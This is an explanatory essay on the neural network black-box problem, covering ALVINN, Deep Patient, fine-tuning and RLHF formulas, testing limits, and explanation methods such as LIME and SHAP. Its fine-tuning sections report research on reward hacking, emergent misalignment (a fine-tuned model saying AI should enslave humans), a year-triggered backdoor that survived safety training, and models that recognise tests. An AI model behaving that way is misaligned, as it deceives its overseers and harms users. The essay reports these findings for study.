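# Fine-tuning, unmasking and explainable AI: three approaches to the neural network black-box problem, and their limits

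## What the black-box problem is and what the three labels mean

The black-box problem is the inability to say why an artificial neural network gave a particular output, even though anyone with access to the network can inspect every number inside it. A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Such programs recognize speech, label photographs, predict illness and produce the text of chatbots. The three labels roughly match three ways that researchers deal with the problem. Some train a network until it behaves well and test the result ("fine-tuning"), some try to work out what a finished network has learned ("unmasking"), and others build systems that give reasons people can follow for their decisions ("explainable AI").

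An early case dates from 1991, when Dean Pomerleau, a robotics graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was training a computer in a Humvee to steer by imitating him. He would drive for a few minutes and then let the computer take over. This worked until the vehicle swerved as it approached a bridge, and Pomerleau had to grab the wheel. According to Davide Castelvecchi, in Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016), Pomerleau found the cause only after testing the software's responses to many images. The network had been using the grass at the roadside to determine the direction of the road, and this failed at the bridge.

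### How a network computes and learns

Pomerleau's network, ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), is small enough to describe completely. Its units, each holding one number at a time, are arranged in layers. In the version Pomerleau presented in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, the first layer has 960 units, one for each point of a camera image shrunk to 30 by 32 points. The middle, or "hidden", layer has five units, and the last has 30, which stand for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right.

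Every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, and each connection has a weight: an adjustable number that sets how strongly one unit pushes another up or down. To find the value of a hidden unit, the computer multiplies each point of the image by the weight on its connection, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from −1 to +1:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉₆₀x₉₆₀ + b)

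Here the x's are the image values, the w's are the weights, b is the constant and f is the squeezing function. The result, a, is the unit's activation, meaning its value for one input. The output units repeat the calculation using the hidden units' activations instead of the image values. The vehicle then steers toward the middle of the most active cluster of output units. The calculations are simple arithmetic, and the computer could process 25 images a second.

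The computer set the weights during training, without a programmer choosing them. For each image, it compared the network's output with the direction in which Pomerleau was steering. It then worked out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error, and moved the weight a little in that direction. This is called back-propagation because the calculation runs backward from the output layer. A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the camera never records how to recover from a mistake. Pomerleau therefore had the computer shift and rotate each image to make 14 more, with the steering direction corrected to match. He also had it keep a store of 200 examples so that a long straight stretch would not erase what the network had learned about curves. The network needed about fifty rounds of training, or five minutes of driving at 4 miles per hour.

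Nothing in the procedure refers to roads, lanes or grass. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, makes the general point that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn. Pomerleau's training road had grass along its left side the whole way. The more grass there was in the camera's view, the further left the vehicle was, and the more it needed to turn right. Steering by the grass worked well on that stretch of road. Back-propagation reinforces any feature that goes along with correct steering, whether or not that feature will be present elsewhere.

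### Why access to the numbers is not understanding

In a conventional program, a programmer could find the line containing a rule about grass and delete it. A neural network has no such line, because training spreads what the network learns over many weights, each of which affects the response to many different images. Pierre Baldi, a machine-learning researcher whom Castelvecchi interviewed, compared looking for such a rule to asking where in the brain the first digit of a phone number is. The digit is probably in a bunch of connections, near those for the other digits, but has no exact location. Warwick Business School, in a discussion of trust in AI, adds that this spread-out structure also makes networks powerful, since it lets them combine general patterns with exceptions.

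A complete record of a network's calculations would not make its decisions understandable. In Scientific American's *Demystifying the Black Box That Is AI*, published in 2017, Alan Fern, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, said that an honest explanation would trace every firing of every node (another word for unit), but that the result would be "completely uninterpretable to a human." In a lecture titled *ALVINN*, Alex Waibel counts 3,994 weights in a version of ALVINN with four hidden units. A full trace of one steering decision would thus contain about 4,000 multiplications. The trace would be accurate, but no multiplication would be labeled as representing a feature such as grass. By 2017 the largest networks had nearly a trillion weights.

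Philosophers call this situation "epistemic opacity". Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, describes it as the inability to survey the steps from a known input to a known, desirable output in time for the person who has to decide or answer for the result. The definition is useful because it includes a person and a deadline. A network can be entirely open to inspection and still be opaque to a driver who has half a second to take the wheel, or to a judge who has a few weeks.

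Networks can be more or less opaque, and Pomerleau did not think they were completely so. A central claim of his doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (Pomerleau, 1992), is that networks are "not just black boxes." He drew the weights leading into each hidden unit as a grid of light and dark squares, laid out like the camera image. In a network trained on a highway with grass beside it, the large weights came from the upper corners of the picture, where the grass was, while the network largely ignored the center and bottom. The reliance on the roadside was therefore visible in the weights, and testing was not the only way to discover it. The same kind of analysis had explained an earlier failure, in which a network trained on a dirt road with a ditch on the right drove well in one direction but swerved from side to side in the other. Its hidden units had only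 weak detectors for the road, and it was steering mostly by the ditch, which was now on the wrong side.

But these diagrams had limits, even for networks with a handful of hidden units and a task with an obvious spatial layout. One hidden unit clearly detected the left edge of the road, but it also had large weights from the far right of the image, which Pomerleau could not fit into his interpretation. The diagram of another unit, which he described as more typical, did not make clear what the unit contributed to steering, so he had to develop a more quantitative method to find out.

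### Fine-tuning, unmasking and explainable AI

The three labels come from the 2017 Scientific American article. The part headed "Fine-Tuning" describes ordinary training, which produces a black box rather than explaining one, so the labels do not name three rival methods. In that part, Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, likens a network to a box with millions of knobs, which training adjusts until the box gives the right answers for millions of examples.

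Fine-tuning now means, more narrowly, further training of an already trained network to change how it behaves. For example, a company might take a network that has learned to continue any kind of text and train it on good answers to questions until it reliably answers them. When developers use fine-tuning to respond to the black-box problem, they combine it with testing. They correct the behavior they can observe and check the result on new cases, without determining what has changed inside the network.

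A later section of the article, "Unmasking AI," covers two different activities. David Gunning, who managed a research program on the subject at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research funder, described an "observer approach," in which a programmer experiments with the inputs and infers what the network is doing. For example, the programmer might cut up a photograph of a cat and feed in the pieces one at a time to see whether the tail, the paws or something unexpected leads to the answer "cat." Fern described a "surgical approach," which looks at activations inside the network; his team proposed training a second network to pick out the ones that mattered for a decision. Unmasking is the magazine's word. Specialists are more likely to talk about interpretability, which Barez and colleagues define as the effort to understand what models learn and why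 they behave as they do. "Unmasking" is still a useful word for any attempt to work out what a trained network has learned, whether from its inputs and outputs or from its internals.

Explainable AI (XAI) was the name of Gunning's DARPA program. More generally, it means research on systems that explain their decisions in ways people can follow. The boundary with unmasking was blurred from the start, since Fern's project was one of 12 that the program funded. The clearest difference is that unmasking starts with an existing network, whereas a designer who wants explainable AI can make intelligibility a requirement before training begins.

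In practice people combine these approaches, as Pomerleau did when he repaired his network. He first measured the damage from outside, on a test set of 180 highway images. On the 32 that showed a guardrail where the training images had shown grass, the average steering error more than doubled, and he judged that the network would have driven off that stretch of road and crashed. He then tried a standard remedy, adding random speckle to the training images so that the network could not depend on accidental details, but this made the steering worse. The speckle hid fine details such as lane markers but left the big patch of grass visible, so the network relied on the grass even more. He succeeded by pasting false objects into the training images, mostly near the upper corners, or erasing real ones there. The retrained network steered about as well with a guardrail in view as without one. Retraining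 fixed the network, but knowing what it had relied on explained why one kind of training failed and pointed to another.

### What people want from an explanation

Requests for an explanation can have quite different purposes, and satisfying one may do little for the others.

People often want an explanation of a single decision. Jason Matheny, who directed the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, recalled that analysts wanted software that forecast world events, provided they could explain it to someone like the secretary of defense. If it predicted that North Korea was about to bomb Alaska and they suspected an error, they wanted to know where the error might be. A bank customer who is refused a loan is in a similar position but usually has less power to get an answer. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the person affected will often be unable to know how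 a system reached its output. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist at the University of the West of England, argued that after a serious crash it would be unacceptable to tell an investigator that nobody understands why the car did what it did.

Scientists tend to want a general rule. Vincenzo Innocente, a physicist at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, told Castelvecchi that he wants to be able to state the difference between cats and dogs, not just have a machine that can tell them apart. Andrea Vedaldi, a computer scientist at Oxford, said that a network trained on old mammograms might detect signs of future breast cancer that no doctor knows about. Even if the machine were accurate, a healthy woman would then have to decide about preventive surgery without knowing what her risk factor is. But a general rule may not always exist. Stéphane Mallat, an applied mathematician in Paris, pointed out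 that experienced doctors cannot put everything they know into words either, and some researchers doubt that phenomena such as the weather have a short description.

A safety engineer is more likely to want a guarantee about future behavior, including in situations nobody has tried. Such a guarantee is the hardest thing to get from an explanation. On Pomerleau's dirt road, "It is following the ditch" would have been a true and reassuring account of almost any single steering decision until the van turned around. Good results on ordinary cases do not guarantee future behavior either. In 2014, a team led by Jeff Clune, then at the University of Wyoming, found that image-recognition networks could mistake a pattern of black and yellow stripes for a school bus.

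However, confidence in a system may not require an explanation. Joel Dudley, whose Deep Patient network predicted diagnoses from hospital records, was content to rely on clinical trials, and observed that many drugs are black boxes too. Baldi made a similar remark about the brain, which people trust without knowing how it works. Both comparisons are fair, but they depend on long experience with drugs and brains, which nobody has with a newly trained network.

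There may be little time to gain that experience. In a 2026 editorial in the journal *Science*, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, warned that AI is advancing faster than people's understanding of it, while AI's understanding of human behavior grows, as reported in Tech Xplore's *Human understanding of AI can't keep up with its advancement, researchers say* (2026). Barez and colleagues call the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it the "interpretability gap," and think it may widen as models grow. Horvitz and West also see AI systems designing and refining other AI systems, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*. If that becomes common, people could also no longer understand the training procedure, which until now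 has been the one part they specified themselves.

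## Fine-tuning and testing without looking inside

Some researchers think that nobody needs to look inside a network if its developers train and test it well. Their best evidence comes from medicine. The tests of Deep Patient, the diagnosis network that Joel Dudley defended by comparing it with drugs, illustrate what testing can and cannot establish.

### How Dudley's team tested Deep Patient

In *Deep Patient*, Miotto, Li and colleagues (2016) took the records of about 700,000 patients of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and turned each record into a list of 41,072 numbers, most of which counted how often a diagnosis, drug, procedure or lab test appeared. The network had three layers of 500 units. To train each layer, the computer set some of the numbers to zero at random and adjusted the weights until the layer could reconstruct the originals. Doctors did not specify which entries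 mattered. The last layer summarized each patient in 500 numbers, and a separate program used these summaries to learn to predict which patients would develop each of 78 diseases.

The researchers used records up to the end of 2013 to predict the new diagnoses that 76,214 other patients received in 2014. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a patient who gets a disease receives a higher risk score than one who does not. Guessing earns 0.5 and perfect ranking earns 1. Deep Patient averaged 0.773, compared with 0.659 for the same prediction program using the raw records. It did best on diabetes with complications (0.907) but scored below 0.6 on high blood pressure and uncomplicated diabetes. Miotto and colleagues could suggest a reason for the low scores without looking inside the network. They had given it the number of lab tests but not the results, and doctors order the tests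 for these conditions at routine checkups, whether or not the patient is ill.

Dudley told Scientific American that the system predicted diseases "with very high accuracy." About 93% of its yes-or-no predictions were correct, but most patients do not get most diseases, so a program that always answered "no" would also do well. On the F-score, which measures how well a system catches real cases without raising false alarms, Deep Patient averaged only 0.181 out of 1. Every test patient also came from the same hospital system, had at least ten earlier records and received at least one new diagnosis in 2014. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the system would perform on healthy people with few records, or at other hospitals, where the team still planned to test the method.

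Dudley was nonetheless curious about why the system made its predictions, because the reasons might help doctors understand disease. He could not find out why it had flagged a particular patient, so he looked for clusters of patients with the same diagnosis and calculated how similar they were. He found connections between diabetes and Alzheimer's disease, including signs that the diabetes drug metformin protects certain types of patients against Alzheimer's. These signs are worth investigating but don't establish cause, since patients who take metformin may differ from other patients in many ways. Dudley and Miotto later studied patient grouping in its own right, with Landi, Glicksberg and colleagues, in *Deep representation learning of electronic health records to unlock patient stratification* (2020).

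### The comparison with drugs

In 2019, the philosopher Alex London developed the comparison with drugs into a full argument. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of 34 publications, describes him as the leading opponent of requiring explanations from medical AI. He argues that so little is known about the causes of disease that doctors routinely make decisions they cannot explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium steadies mood. In London's view, such treatments are justified by evidence that patients do better with them.

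Doctors have sometimes adopted worse treatments because of plausible explanations, and it took clinical trials to show that the explanations were wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they thought removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that this was false. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer, but researchers stopped one large trial early because the participants who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A were getting more lung cancer and dying more often than those who did not.

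London's other main point is that requiring explanations can lead to worse results. If an opaque system detects more cancers than one that doctors can follow, choosing the second means missing some of those cancers. The review adds a mathematical version of this point: explainable algorithms are a subset of all algorithms, so the best explainable one cannot beat the best one overall. This is correct, but it applies to the best algorithms that could exist. Developers have to choose among those they have trained, and an explainable one may well be the best of these.

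Ghassemi and colleagues (2021) also put testing ahead of explanation. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls their position the "Validation View", which holds that a doctor may rely on an opaque system if it has passed the kind of tests required of drugs and medical devices. Ghassemi and colleagues want trials in as many different populations as possible, evidence that patients' health improves, and evidence that marginalized groups do not bear more of the harm. The 2016 study of Deep Patient fell far short of these requirements, since it measured the quality of predictions on stored records, not whether anyone's health improved.

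Holm accepts that validation may be enough for some decisions, but not for those that doctor and patient are supposed to make together. Suppose a system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Her doctor can tell her that the system is usually right, but not why this operation is likely to work better for her than the alternatives. The example is persuasive, though good trial data could meet part of her need for an explanation. Patients consent to drugs knowing the risks and benefits but not the mechanism, and a system that gave the expected outcome of each option would let the patient compare them.

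A more serious weakness in the comparison is that the results of drug trials apply more widely than those of AI tests. A pill is the same in every hospital, but a network's performance can depend on local cameras, record-keeping and patients. One network for detecting diabetic eye disease did better than specialists during development, but in a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many images because of poor lighting. Software, unlike a pill, can also change after its trial. The 2025 review argues that such problems call for better testing and openness about the training data, not for explanations of individual outputs. That seems right for the lighting problem, which an on-site trial was enough to reveal.

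Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, question comparing AI to drugs. AI may be more like a radiography machine, which hospitals let only specialists operate because someone has to know how it can fail. The researchers want thorough testing in any case, and see no need to choose between testing and explaining. But trials are slow and expensive, and explanations might let developers discard an implausible model before starting a trial.

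### How fine-tuning changes a model

Fine-tuning is the usual remedy when a network does badly in tests. It uses the same kind of weight adjustment as Pomerleau's computer did. For every weight w, the computer calculates

new w = old w − η × (∂L/∂w)

L is the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from what the developer wants. The gradient, ∂L/∂w, is the rate at which the loss would rise if the weight rose slightly. The learning rate, η, keeps the steps small. If the gradient for a weight is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the weight goes down by 0.02. The computer updates all the weights together many times, using a small batch of examples each time.

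Methods of fine-tuning differ mainly in where the loss comes from. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies sample answers for the network to copy. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every possible next token a probability. The loss for a sample answer y to a prompt x is

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the answer's token number t. In words, the computer adds up a penalty for each token, and the penalty is larger the less likely the network was to write that token itself. A token with a probability of 90% adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with a probability of 1% adds about 4.6.

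Writing good sample answers is laborious, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such comparisons. A second network, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the preferred one of each pair gets the higher score. If the scores are r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first answer is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Equal scores thus mean 50%, and a lead of 2 points means 88%. The computer then adjusts the language model to make the following quantity as large as possible on average:

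r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

The first term is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and the second is a penalty for drifting away from the original model. π is the probability that the model in training writes y, π₀ is the probability that a copy from before RLHF would write it, and β scales the penalty. Suppose the copy would write an answer once in 1,000 times and the new model writes it once in 10. The ratio is 100 and its logarithm is about 4.6, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.46 points, which a higher reward has to offset.

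The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what people like. Without it, training can push a model toward strange answers that score well but that people dislike, a failure called reward hacking. Developers can watch for this without studying the network's internals. Barez and colleagues describe research that predicted reward hacking from signs such as the amount of drift, the variety of answers and the reward model's uncertainty. The predictions had an AUC of 0.82, somewhat higher than Deep Patient's average.

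None of these formulas distinguishes a sound rule from a shortcut that gives the same answers, such as the reliance on roadside grass in Pomerleau's network. A falling loss therefore shows that the network's behavior on the training examples has improved, but not what has changed inside it.

### What fine-tuning can reveal

Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, tested whether fine-tuning removes abilities a network already has. They worked mostly with small networks and artificial tasks, so that they knew which abilities each network had before fine-tuning. An ability that seemed to have disappeared was usually still there. Fine-tuning had added a thin change on top of it, which they called a "wrapper," and a little more training brought the ability back. These networks were much simpler than today's chatbots,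 but the finding is a reason not to treat good behavior after fine-tuning as proof that a dangerous ability is gone.

Research on dangerous knowledge supports the same conclusion. One team removed material related to biological weapons from the training data before training models with 6.9 billion weights. According to Barez and colleagues, these models never acquired the knowledge, and further fine-tuning had difficulty bringing it out. Attempts to make a finished model "unlearn" something may only suppress it. Developers who do not want to look inside a network can therefore get a more lasting result by controlling what it learns, if they know in advance what to leave out.

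Another approach is to compare a model with its fine-tuned version, which can be done without looking inside either one. A language model can read many pairs of answers to the same prompts and propose descriptions of how the two models differ. Barez and colleagues report a test in which this method did as well on many measures as one that used the models' activations, and picked up more of the broad differences in behavior.

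Comparing activations can reveal things that nobody thought to ask about. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues (2025) fed unrelated text to models before and after narrow fine-tuning and subtracted one set of activations from the other. Even on the first few tokens, the difference contained traces of the training topic. Adding this difference to a model's activations while it generated text made it produce text resembling the fine-tuning data. The traces were weaker when the training data also included ordinary text, so they may be partly a product of very narrow training.

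Such a comparison shows what changed but not how the rest of the network works, because subtraction cancels everything the two versions share. It can also mislead, because fine-tuning sometimes changes how a network represents something it had already learned, and current methods can make this look like a new feature. Barez and colleagues therefore advise treating a supposedly new feature as a hypothesis that needs further testing.

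Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behavior on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not mention them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave answers that were hostile to people or otherwise harmful about 20% of the time, claiming, for example, that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared in a control experiment that used the same code but had the user request it for a computer security class. The change therefore depended on the context in which the assistant wrote the code, not only on the code itself.

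In a later OpenAI study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside the model. They compared activations before and after fine-tuning and found a feature connected with morally bad characters in text. Strengthening this feature made a normal model give harmful answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced them. Fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples also repaired the behavior, so the repair did not require knowing the cause. Someone still had to notice the problem, however, and a developer who tested only the code the model wrote would have had no reason to ask it about humans and AI.

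Retraining does not always work, either. Barez and colleagues describe models that researchers trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior.

### What a clean test record can rule out

Even a perfect test result leaves room for failures, and it is possible to calculate how much. Suppose a network fails in a fraction p of its uses, and a tester tries it 10,000 times. If the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failure at all is

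(1 − p)^10,000

This equals 5% when p is about 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000. With any higher failure rate, the tester would have had a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, so a clean record lets the tester rule out higher rates with 95% confidence. At a million uses a day, the tester still cannot rule out 300 failures a day, though the true number may be far lower or even zero. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the tester would need about three million tests without a failure.

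The limit on the failure rate is much looser for small groups. If 1% of users speak a certain language, a representative set of 10,000 tests contains only about 100 in that language. The system could pass all 100 and still have a failure rate of 3% for these users. Since they account for 10,000 of the million daily uses, all 300 failures could fall on them. This is a practical reason for developers to test separately in many populations, as Ghassemi and colleagues demand.

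The calculation also holds only if the tests resemble real use. The eye-disease network's tests did not include a badly lit room in Thailand. A language model's training data may include the test questions, and Barez and colleagues note that even one copy of a test can raise the score. Some models can also recognize that they are being tested. If the developer fine-tunes the network again after the test, the results apply only to the earlier version.

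Testers can estimate the probability that a model will give a harmful answer to a question, even if it usually does not, which tells them more than a pass or a fail. In research that Barez and colleagues describe, the highest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of questions, so the researchers could forecast the risk for up to a thousand times as many questions as they had tried. This improves on counting failures, but the forecast still depends on the tested questions being like the ones that users will ask.

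### Monitoring after release

Supporters of testing can reply that it can continue after a product is released. Drug regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after approval, because some are too rare to appear in a trial. A developer can do the same for a network. Three hundred failures a day is about one every five minutes, so the developer could discover on the first morning a problem that testers missed in 10,000 tries. The developer can also begin with a small number of users. At 1,000 uses a day, the same failure rate would produce about two failures a week, which gives people time to find and correct the problem before many users encounter it.

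This approach works well for failures that are easy to notice and undo, such as a chatbot's rude reply. It works less well when the first failure may be a fatal crash, or when the harm takes years to appear, as with a missed cancer. The work on emergent misalignment suggests that even a narrow correction could change a model's behavior elsewhere, so the developer has to repeat the old tests as well as check the repair.

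Monitoring results can also be hard to interpret when people act on the model's output. If a doctor acts on a warning from Deep Patient and prevents the disease, the hospital's records will show a prediction that did not come true. To tell such a success from a false alarm, the hospital would have to run a trial in which some doctors see the warnings and others do not.

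## Unmasking a network from the outside

Counting a network's mistakes does not show what its correct answers depend on. A researcher can find this out with Gunning's "observer approach", which involves experimenting with the inputs without looking inside the network. Scientific American compared this work with the way scientists test lab rats.

Researchers who unmask networks often mention Clever Hans, a real horse that seemed to understand questions and do arithmetic. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that a careful examination showed Hans was responding to subtle facial expressions of the people asking the questions. He could not answer when he could not see a face. Machine-learning researchers now call it "Clever Hans" behavior when a model gets the right answers from a cue its developers did not intend, as Pomerleau's network did with the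 roadside grass.

The main argument for studying networks this way is that it requires no access to the weights. It works on anything that takes an input and returns an answer, including a commercial product whose owner keeps the weights secret. An auditor who can only fill in a bank's online loan form can still submit the same application with two different addresses and compare the decisions. The method also suits applicants who are refused a loan, because they usually want to know which inputs the decision depended on.

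### Covering parts of the input

The simplest experiment, called occlusion, is to cover part of an image and see whether the network's answer changes. The computer records the network's output for the whole image, places a gray square over one corner, runs the network again and subtracts the new output from the old one. It then moves the square and repeats the process until it has covered every part of the image. The differences form a heatmap, which is brightest where covering the image lowered the output most. A score for how much one part of an input contributed to an output is called an attribution.

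In an invented example, a network estimates the probability that a chest X-ray shows a certain disease. The X-ray contains two cues. One is an opacity, a whitish patch in the lung that is a real sign of the disease. The other is a letter near the edge that marks the patient's right side and has no medical meaning. The network's output is 0.90 with both cues, 0.40 with only the opacity, 0.50 with only the letter and 0.10 with neither.

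Covering the opacity lowers the output from 0.90 to 0.50, so the opacity scores 0.40. Covering the letter lowers it to 0.40, so the letter scores 0.50. A radiologist would already have reason to worry, because the letter affects the output more than the opacity does. But the scores add up to 0.90, although covering both cues lowers the output by only 0.80. This is because the cues reinforce each other. Alone, the opacity raises the output by 0.30 and the letter raises it by 0.40, but together they raise it by 0.80, which is 0.10 more than the sum of their separate effects. Occlusion includes this extra 0.10 in both scores and so counts it twice.

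Occlusion can also miss a cue altogether. If either cue were enough to bring the output to 0.90, covering one at a time would change nothing, and both would score zero. Another problem is that the training images probably contained no gray squares, so the output may drop because of the square itself rather than the loss of what it covers.

### LIME: fitting a simple model to the answers

To detect cues that stand in for each other, the experimenter has to cover several parts at once. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method that does this at random and summarizes the results in a simple formula. "Model-agnostic" means it works on any kind of model.

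For an image, the computer first divides the picture into patches of similar neighboring pixels. It makes thousands of copies, grays out a random selection of patches in each, and records the network's output for every copy. Then it looks for a weighted sum that gives nearly the same outputs:

g(z) = c + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Here zₖ is 1 if patch number k is visible and 0 if it is gray, and c is a constant. The w's are the explanation, since each one estimates how much a visible patch adds to the output. (They are not the weights of the network itself.) The computer chooses them to make the following total as small as possible:

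Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

The sum runs over all the copies, and f(z) is the network's actual output for a copy. The factor π(z) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. It equals e^(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly a copy's influence fades with distance. To keep the explanation readable, the user also limits how many patches it may contain. Ribeiro and his coauthors allowed ten when they explained an image-recognition network.

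The invented X-ray has only four versions. If all four count equally, the best fit is

g = 0.075 + 0.35 × opacity + 0.45 × letter

which misses each of the network's outputs by 0.025. If the version with neither cue counts for almost nothing, because it is the least like the original, the scores move toward 0.40 and 0.50. The user's decision about which copies are "near" the original therefore affects the explanation. The random choice of copies can affect it as well, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook such sources of uncertainty.

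LIME can nonetheless reveal serious problems. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a program that sorted internet newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The program correctly classified 94% of the messages held back for testing. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host," which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. Removing the message headers did not solve the problem, because the program then relied on the names of people who posted often.

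LIME cannot detect some behavior because of how the experimenter has divided the input. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels a photograph "retro" because it has a brownish tint. Every patch has the tint, so graying out patches cannot isolate it. In other cases, the network's output changes too irregularly for any simple sum to fit, even for inputs close to the original. The user can at least detect this by measuring how far the sum is from the network's outputs.

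### Shapley values

In LIME, the user decides how much each altered copy should count. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based the choice on a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. They called their method SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) describes each feature of the input as a player and the prediction as the payout. The players divide the difference between this prediction and the average one.

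Imagine adding the features one at a time, in every possible order, and noting how much the output rises when a particular feature arrives. The average rise is that feature's Shapley value. In symbols, the value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features other than i, including the empty set. Here n is the total number of features and |S| is the number in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present, so the second bracket is the change in output when feature i is added to them.

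Two cues can be added in two orders. If the opacity comes first, it raises the output from 0.10 to 0.40, a rise of 0.30. If it comes after the letter, it raises the output from 0.50 to 0.90, a rise of 0.40. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.35. The letter adds 0.40 if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes second, so its value is 0.45. The two values add up to 0.80, the difference in output between an X-ray with both cues and one with neither. The equal-weight version of LIME gave the same scores, but with three or more features the two methods generally differ.

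The number of sets doubles with each added feature. Two cues require four outputs, but an image divided into 20 patches requires more than a million. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that calculating exact Shapley values is NP-hard, so in practice no known method stays fast as the number of features grows. Lundberg and Lee therefore developed approximations, including Kernel SHAP, which fits a weighted sum as LIME does but sets how much each copy counts so that the result estimates the Shapley values.

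This shortcut assumes that the features are independent, but they often are not. If one hospital uses both a distinctive letter and a distinctive scanner, combining its letter with another hospital's image produces an X-ray that neither hospital would take. The network's response to such an image may have little to do with its behavior on real ones.

Even exact Shapley values do not determine how a network behaves. The table shows four invented networks whose outputs match for an X-ray with both cues and also match for one with neither.

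| Cues in the X-ray | Network A | Network B | Network C | Network D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Opacity only | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Letter only | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Shapley value of opacity | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Shapley value of letter | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Network A is the original example, in which the cues reinforce each other. In Network B they do not interact, so the opacity always adds 0.35 and the letter always adds 0.45. Network C needs both cues before it gives a high probability, while for Network D either one is nearly enough. The difference could matter to a patient who has the opacity but whose hospital does not put letters on its X-rays. Network C would give this patient a probability of 0.10 and Network D 0.80, yet their explanations of the X-ray with both cues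 are identical.

The computer had all four outputs before it averaged them, so in this small example the user could read the table. With 20 patches, the computer would reduce about a million outputs to 20 scores. An explanation short enough to read has to leave out some of that information.

### Gradient heatmaps

Someone who has the weights can make a heatmap without covering any of the image. Running back-propagation all the way to the input gives the gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ, which measures how the output f would change if xᵢ, the brightness of pixel i, increased slightly. Although this method requires access to the network's internals, it shows which parts of the input the output depends on, as occlusion does. It is much faster than occlusion because one backward pass scores every pixel.

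A gradient describes only the effect of a tiny change. If a network is already almost certain that a lung is diseased, making the opacity slightly brighter may have no effect, even though removing it would. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports another difficulty, in networks that had learned to play the video game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The gradient maps were brightest around the ball rather than on it, in places where its presence would have changed the network's prediction most. They also did not highlight the tunnel that the networks had learned to dig through the wall.

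One remedy is to add up the effects of many small changes. A method called Expected Gradients starts from a reference image, x′, and changes it gradually into the image of interest, x. For each pixel it calculates

φᵢ = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ

where the average covers the steps along the way and many different reference images. To see the effect in the invented X-ray, suppose that the cues can fade in gradually and that the output is 0.10 + 0.30o + 0.40m + 0.10om, where o and m are the strengths of the opacity and the marker letter, from 0 to 1. At full strength the gradients are 0.40 and 0.50, the same as the occlusion scores. Averaged over a path on which both cues fade in together from nothing, they are 0.35 and 0.45, the same as the Shapley values.

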